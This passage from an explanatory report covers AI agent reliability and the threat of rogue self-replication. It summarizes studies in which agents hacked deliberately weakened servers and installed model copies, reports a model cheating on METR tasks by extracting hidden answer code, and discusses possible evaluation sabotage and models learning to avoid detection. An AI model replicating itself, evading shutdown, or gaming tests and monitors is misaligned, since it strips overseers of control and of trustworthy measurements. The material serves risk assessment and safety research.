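These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows what the average would be for agents outside a laboratory. A population below the threshold can do harm before it disappears. If each instance has an average of 0.9 successors, one instance leads to an average of ten instances in total, counting itself.

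A shared cause of failure reduces the advantage of having many lines. Copies of one model have the same weaknesses, so a single security fix might stop them all. Suppose conditions are equally likely to give every instance an average of 0.8 or 1.6 successors. The overall average is still 1.2, and one line's chance of survival barely changes, at 32 percent. But the chance that at least one of ten lines survives falls from 98 to 50 percent, because they all die out in bad conditions.

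Only successors that can reproduce count toward the average. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) tested this with tiny language models that each wrote the program and data for training their offspring. In one line followed for three generations, 43 of 60 offspring programs were exact copies, and none of the altered ones worked. At that rate, a model that produced one offspring program would leave an average of 0.72 working successors, too few for its line to last. Producing two would raise the average to 1.43. In another experiment, a sterile type of model that took almost no resources to produce drove its whole population extinct.

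A large model could replicate by copying its own files exactly, without training a new model. The hard part is getting a computer that can run the copy, setting it up there and keeping it running.

### Rogue replication

Much of the current discussion goes back to METR's 2024 analysis *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which defined agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct type of threat. A modest version of the worry is that agents of roughly human ability might be hard to shut down completely, even if governments tried hard. Such agents would probably need further abilities or far more resources to take over or cause a disaster.

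In its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR considered even a 20-hour time horizon too short for rogue replication. It gave examples of tasks that would take an expert more than 20 hours, including setting up a language model service that keeps working when hardware fails, which a self-hosting agent might well need. An agent with a 40-hour horizon would probably succeed at such a task more often than not. METR did not say what horizon would be long enough.

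AI companies have given replication less weight in their safety policies. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic no longer lists replication among the abilities that trigger its stronger "ASL-3" safeguards, and that OpenAI has moved it to a research category that does not hold up releases.

### Tests of self-replication

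Before 2025, evaluators mostly tested the skills needed for self-replication one at a time, and they found that agents lacked the planning and persistence for some of them. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai et al., 2025) tested the whole task and reported that existing systems could do it. An agent using the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B succeeded 70 percent of the time, though the researchers had given it access to the computer it was to copy itself to.

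The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives results from 11 tests of simplified versions of the separate skills. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60 percent. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power. They were weaker at installing a copy and at keeping access to the computer it ran on, the skills that matter most for lasting operation. An agent with an independent 60 percent chance of success at each of four stages would complete all four about 13 percent of the time.

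Air and colleagues, who work with the nonprofit Palisade Research, tested whether agents could break into a computer and set up a working copy of a model there. The last column below gives the smallest number of independent attempts that would yield an average of more than one copy at the measured rate:

| Model | Successful runs | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6 percent) | 19 |
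| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 (16 percent) | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81 percent) | 2 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | unknown |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33 percent) | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33 percent) | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 of 47 (19 percent) | 6 |

The counts leave out runs in which the model refused the task. If refusals count as failures, the rate for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B falls from 19 to 7 percent.

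The Claude and GPT agents could not copy themselves, because their developers keep the model files private. They installed a Qwen model instead, so Claude Opus 4.6's 81 percent success rate is weak evidence about later generations, in which the weaker Qwen model would have to carry out the attacks. When copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B attacked further computers, they succeeded 9 percent of the time in the second generation and 6 percent in the third. At 6 percent, an instance would need 17 attempts to average more than one successor.

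Third-generation copies took full control of the target in 96 percent of runs, compared with 64 percent in the first generation, but they failed in most runs while installing the next copy. Agents are rapidly getting better at ordinary technical work like installation, so the low success rates may not last.

Air and colleagues also counted a run as a success once the new copy answered requests, even if that copy could not replicate itself. When the agent also had to launch its successor's next attack, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 2 of 32 runs. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three others, on three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. At its measured success rate of one in three, three successes in a row would happen about once in 27 tries, so the demonstration shows that such a chain is possible but not how often it would succeed.

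The researchers made the targets easy to attack by giving each a deliberate weakness, telling the agents where to find it, and leaving out the usual defenses. Every target also had the specialized chips needed to run the model, which few computers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think that finding suitable machines would probably be the main obstacle in practice. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes a critic who compared the test environments to "soft jelly". In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts said they worried more about criminals using agents than about agents acting on their own.

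Researchers disagree about how easy such spread would be to notice. Hintze expects people would easily notice a current large model spreading covertly, because it needs so much computing power. Air and colleagues agree that replication leaves signs, but point out that each copy took only 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intruder. In 10 days, a chain of copies could reach at least 240 generations if it never ran out of targets.

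An agent would also have to try to replicate itself. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts by the end of 2025. Air and colleagues cite another test in which more than half of the models tried when researchers put them under operational pressure and gave them the means.

### Whether an agent could pay its way

An agent that does not steal its computing power has to pay for it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) gives the break-even condition over any chosen period as

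expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

The cost of failed attempts depends on the hazard. An informal estimate from February 2026 used both a constant hazard and a Weibull curve of shape 0.7, under which the hazard falls over time. It assumed that an agent takes 80 steps to do an hour of human work, at 22 cents a step, so each attempt costs $17.60. A person would charge $150 for that hour, so the agent is cheaper if it needs fewer than about 8.5 attempts per success.

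An agent reaches that limit on tasks 3.1 times as long as its 50 percent horizon if the hazard is constant, and 5 times as long if it falls. With a 40-hour horizon, the average costs per success are as follows:

| Task length | A person's price | Agent's cost, constant hazard | Agent's cost, falling hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | $6,000 | $1,400 | $1,400 |
| 80 hours | $12,000 | $5,600 | $4,300 |
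| 160 hours | $24,000 | $45,000 | $17,500 |

The estimate was that an agent selling week-long jobs, with a second AI model checking its work, could earn two to three million dollars a year. It projected a 40-hour horizon for November 2027, but the best agents reached roughly that length a year earlier. If its other assumptions were right, such businesses would already be possible.

The assumption about prices is the weakest. A customer who can hire the same model directly for about $1,400 per successful job has little reason to pay an unknown seller $6,000. Competition would push the price toward the cost of running the model, leaving the agent with little profit. By the estimate's own figures, about a third of the work the agent delivered would be wrong, even after checking.

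The agent would also have to start the business, and the estimate treated finding customers and setting up payments as a 160-hour project. An agent with a 40-hour horizon would complete it 6 percent of the time under a constant hazard and 16 percent under the falling one. Ten independent attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to 48 and 83 percent, respectively. But if the falling hazard comes from differences between tasks, ten attempts at the same project would help much less, and the 16 percent figure could not be combined with the full benefit of retries.

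There is a little real evidence on whether agents can pay for their own operation. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that run continuously on the open internet with a limited budget, so they need money to keep operating. The paper does not claim that the agents are fully autonomous. In a blog post, *79 days 2370 spent 50 earned*, one such agent reported spending $2,370 over 79 days and earning $50, about 2 percent of its costs. It had published 45 articles and built a small website for other agents, neither of which directly earned any money. This is one agent's own account, and a more capable agent might do better.

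An agent using a small open-weight model could need to earn much less. Air and colleagues say renting a chip that can run Qwen3.6-27B costs one to two dollars an hour, or roughly $700 to $1,400 a month, which is less than ten hours' pay for the professional in the estimate. However, a small model would have a shorter horizon and could sell less work. The agent would not need customers if it stole the money or the computing power, but each theft would give investigators another chance to find it.

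Breaking even is enough to keep one instance running, but a population also needs a surplus to pay for successors. Suppose an instance lasts six months on average, earns $500 a month more than it spends, and needs $2,500 to set up a working successor. Over its lifetime, it can pay for an average of 1.2 successors. If its surplus fell to $400 a month, it could pay for only 0.96, and its line would eventually die out. Copies that sell the same services would also compete for customers, so population growth could itself bring the average number of successors back down to one.

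## How reliable an unsupervised agent must be, and how that could be shown

Suppose a company wants to leave an agent alone for 30 days and will accept a 10 percent chance of a fatal failure, meaning one that ruins the work or does serious damage before anyone steps in. If the hazard is constant and fatal failures come an average of M hours apart, the agent's chance of running for t hours without one is e^(−t/M). Thirty days is 720 hours, so the company needs

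M = 720 / −ln 0.9 = 720 / 0.1054 ≈ 6,800 hours

To do a one-month job, the agent must average more than nine months between fatal failures. Both periods are the agent's running time, whereas a time horizon is measured in hours of human work.

The agent can still make many errors. If it makes 100 a day, it makes 3,000 in the month, and the average number that go unrepaired and prove fatal can be no more than 0.105, or about one in every 28,500 errors.

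| Case | Hours between fatal failures | Fatal errors allowed per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days, 90 percent chance, 100 errors a day | 6,800 | 3.5 |
| Same, with a 50 percent chance | 1,040 | 23 |
| Same, with a 99 percent chance | 71,600 | 0.34 |
| Same, for 1 day | 228 | 105 |
| Same, for 365 days | 83,100 | 0.29 |
| Same, with 10 errors a day | 6,800 | 35 |
| Same, with 1,000 errors a day | 6,800 | 0.35 |

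Shortening the run from 30 days to one seems to help most, since it allows a fatal error rate 30 times as high. But an agent that only just meets the one-day standard has a 4 percent chance of getting through 30 days in a row (0.9^30). Daily reviews solve this problem only if the reviewer can undo the damage, so that a fatal failure loses one day's work instead of the whole month's.

The share of errors that are fatal probably matters most, because it has the most room to improve. An agent that repaired 99.9 percent of its errors, a far higher share than researchers have measured, would still leave three unrepaired in the month. If every unrepaired error were fatal, the agent would have a 5 percent chance of finishing. If backups and spending limits made 99 in 100 of them harmless, that chance would rise to 97 percent. An owner can add those protections without waiting for a better agent.

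### Testing for rare failures

To show that an agent meets the 6,800-hour standard, the company could run it and watch for fatal failures. An agent that just meets the standard would have a 5 percent chance of lasting 20,500 hours without one (e^(−20,500/6,834)). If the company sees no fatal failures in that time, it can be 95 percent confident that the agent is at least that reliable. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the test must last about three times as long as the interval it is meant to establish.

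A single failure raises the required testing time to about 32,400 hours, and two raise it to about 43,000. Even good agents will often need the extra time, since one that is ten times as reliable as the company requires still has a 26 percent chance of a fatal failure during the first 20,500 hours. The testers also have to recognize failures. If they overlook half, perhaps because the agent reported success, they need to test for twice as long.

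One agent would take two years and four months to run for 20,500 hours, and developers replace their models much sooner than that. Cotra noted that Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Outside evaluators may not even have time for one 30-day run. METR had two weeks to evaluate GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. During that time, OpenAI sent it a newer version of the model, then warned that a bug might have affected the results.

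Parallel runs save time, since 29 copies running for 30 days each would provide enough hours in a single month. Running 853 copies for one day each would also provide enough hours, but it would test only the first day of the job. If the hazard grows in proportion to the time an agent has been running, the accumulated risk over 30 days is 900 times that of the first day, instead of 30 times as it would be with a constant hazard. In that case, 853 one-day runs without a failure would establish only a 4 percent chance of surviving the month.

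Slow decline is a realistic worry because agents that work for weeks build up notes, files and code that may contain old mistakes. In the software tests described earlier, agents did much worse when they had to build on their own work. Notes may not help much, since adding memory did not improve the long-task results of any of the ten models in *Beyond pass@1*.

There is little direct evidence from agents left running for weeks. In *ADE-PRF*, Liu (2026) monitored six agents for 15 days and identified two episodes of decline. Liu warns that the quality of an agent's output can fall while the usual measures, such as response time and completed tasks, still look normal. This is weak evidence, because Liu works for the company whose monitoring product the paper describes and measured decline with the company's own score. But a test that only checks whether the agents are still running could miss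 such a decline.

Parallel runs also share conditions that would vary over a longer period. Suppose that an outside change, such as a supplier redesigning its website, stops every copy of the agent once a year on average. If 29 copies run in the same month, there is a 92 percent chance that none of them encounters such a change. Yet this risk alone gives any 30-day run an 8 percent chance of failure, which uses up most of the 10 percent the company allowed. Running the copies in different months would help, but would take longer.

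The copies should also do different jobs, drawn at random from the work the company has in mind. If the agent always fails at a tenth of these jobs, 29 runs of a single job will probably miss the failures, while 29 different jobs have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. METR's six runs per task are enough to estimate an average over many tasks but give little information about any one of them. An agent that passes all six runs of a task could still have a success rate as low as 61 percent on it.

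A company might save time by planting errors and watching whether the agent recovers. Showing that no more than 3.5 in 100,000 errors are fatal would take about 85,000 planted errors, none of them fatal. At two minutes each, these trials would take about 2,800 hours instead of 20,500. However, planted errors may be easier to spot than the agent's own, and they would not reveal a faulty plan the agent would have chosen itself.

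Testing alone is impractical for much rarer failures. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate with 95 percent confidence would require running 1,000 copies of a system for more than 300 years. Safety engineers therefore also examine how a system works. The US aviation regulator requires flight-critical software to behave deterministically, and the nuclear regulator models thousands of ways a reactor could fail. An agent that may respond differently to the same instructions is hard to certify this way, so its owner has to rely more on limiting the damage it can do.

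### Why one success rate is not enough

Two agents that each complete 90 percent of their tasks can be very different to work with. If an agent always fails at the same kind of task, its owner can give those tasks to someone else, which isn't possible when the failures are unpredictable. Failures can also differ in severity, since putting files in the wrong folder does less harm than deleting them.

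Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues at Princeton therefore divided reliability into four dimensions, based on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They measured these with 12 metrics:

| Dimension | What the researchers measured | Why it matters in a 30-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have similar outcomes, actions and costs | Past success is a better guide to future success |
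| Robustness | How much of its success rate the agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions | Conditions will change during the month |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results and is higher for successes than for failures | The agent could stop and ask for help before a likely failure |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm this does | It affects how many errors prove fatal |

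For an overall reliability score, they averaged the first three dimensions. They reported safety separately, because an average could hide rare disasters. Their safety score is

1 − (chance of breaking a rule × average severity when it does)

where severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a severe one. Even this score can look deceptively good. An agent that commits a severe violation in 1 percent of its tasks scores 0.99, but if it does 100 tasks a day, it will commit about 30 severe violations in a month.

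Over 24 months of model releases, success rates rose much more than overall reliability in both of the study's tests. Reliability improved moderately on the customer service test and barely on GAIA's general assistant questions.

Newer models broke fewer rules and had better-calibrated confidence, but they were not reliably more consistent. Most models coped well when the researchers made tools fail with a probability of 20 percent, but many were still sensitive to rewording. In customer service, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, and such errors could build up unnoticed over a month.

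Flat consistency scores are less worrying than they seem, because an agent's consistency can fall as it improves. If an agent goes from always failing at a task to succeeding 70 percent of the time, its consistency score on that task falls from 1 to 0.16. The overall reliability score can therefore stay flat while the agent's chance of finishing a long job rises.

Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that capable enough models will automatically be reliable by saying that this holds only in the limit of perfect accuracy, which current models are far from reaching. This seems right for the agents they tested. But an agent that met the 30-day standard would be much closer to that limit, since it could hardly make so few fatal errors if it avoided them inconsistently.

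They also argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy. A coding assistant that succeeds 90 percent of the time can be useful if a programmer reviews its work, but the same success rate may be unacceptable if nobody does. How much performance falls on longer tasks depends on the kind of work. In *Beyond pass@1*, the average share of a task that agents completed fell from 90 percent on short software tasks to 44 percent on very long ones, but only from 74 to 71 percent in document processing. A month-long trial in document processing would therefore be weak evidence of whether the same agent could maintain a program.

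### Unreliability as a reason for low risk

In its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR treated the model's unreliability as a source of safety. METR measured a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of about 30 minutes. Besides rogue replication, discussed earlier, METR considered whether OpenAI's agents might soon make AI research more than ten times as fast. METR thought this would require automating nearly all engineering work with very little oversight, because reviewing and correcting an agent's code can take more than 10 percent of the time it takes to write the code by hand. If review takes 15 percent of that time, the work can be at most 6.7 times as fast, however quickly the agent writes.

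METR also considered whether the model might have sabotaged the evaluation to hide its abilities. It thought the model was unlikely to have an 80 percent horizon above two hours, and took this unreliability on longer tasks as one reason to doubt that the model could carry out sophisticated sabotage. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 earlier that year had found that further incremental development was unlikely to pose serious risks through faster AI research or rogue replication.

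Later models have passed the levels on which METR based these judgments. The best agents have a 50 percent horizon of about a working week, twice the 20 hours METR had allowed for. Their 80 percent horizon is about four hours even by the lowest conversion given earlier, which is also twice the level METR had considered unlikely. This does not prove that they are dangerous, because METR did not say what horizon would be high enough to make them so.

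Measurements have also become less able to support a claim of low risk. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the answer. The estimated 50 percent horizon depended on how METR counted such runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval |
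|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting cheating as success had raised the estimate only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) likewise puts the model below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

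METR found some reassurance in how openly the model misbehaved. It reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring could catch cheating and attempts to conceal it, the monitoring would probably also catch more dangerous behavior, such as systematic attempts to gain power. But METR said it might worry more about a future model that seemed to behave much better, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

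A risk assessment can also go wrong if it covers only full automation. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticized the report's reliance on a survey of how people used the model, partly because the sample was small, and said the argument did not account for a possible substantial speedup before full automation. Newsroom America reported that METR published a study in November suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. That is well below a tenfold speedup, but it suggests that agents can speed up research while people still correct their mistakes.

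An agent's unreliability is a good reason to expect low risk when the harm requires a long chain of successes, failures would expose the agent, and nobody can try again. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* applied this argument to how robust a rogue deployment could be, not to whether one could start. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the agents plausibly had both the motive and the ability to start one, so much of the reassurance depended on the limit on robustness.

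The gap between what agents can do and what the harm requires must also be large enough to last until the next assessment. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would be followed six months later by one with a horizon of about 127 hours. An assessor who concluded that a harmful project needed a 100-hour horizon could not rely on today's 40-hour horizon to rule the project out for the next six months.

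If an agent succeeds in three of ten test runs, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. A company relying on the agent's work should plan for the low end of that range, while someone assessing the harm it could do should plan for the high end. Scores are especially poor evidence of safety when the agent was short of time, tools or incentive to do well, because they may understate what it could do.

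Unreliability would make an agent fail at a month-long plan to escape control, but it doesn't protect against accidents. It could also make the agent delete a customer database on the first day.
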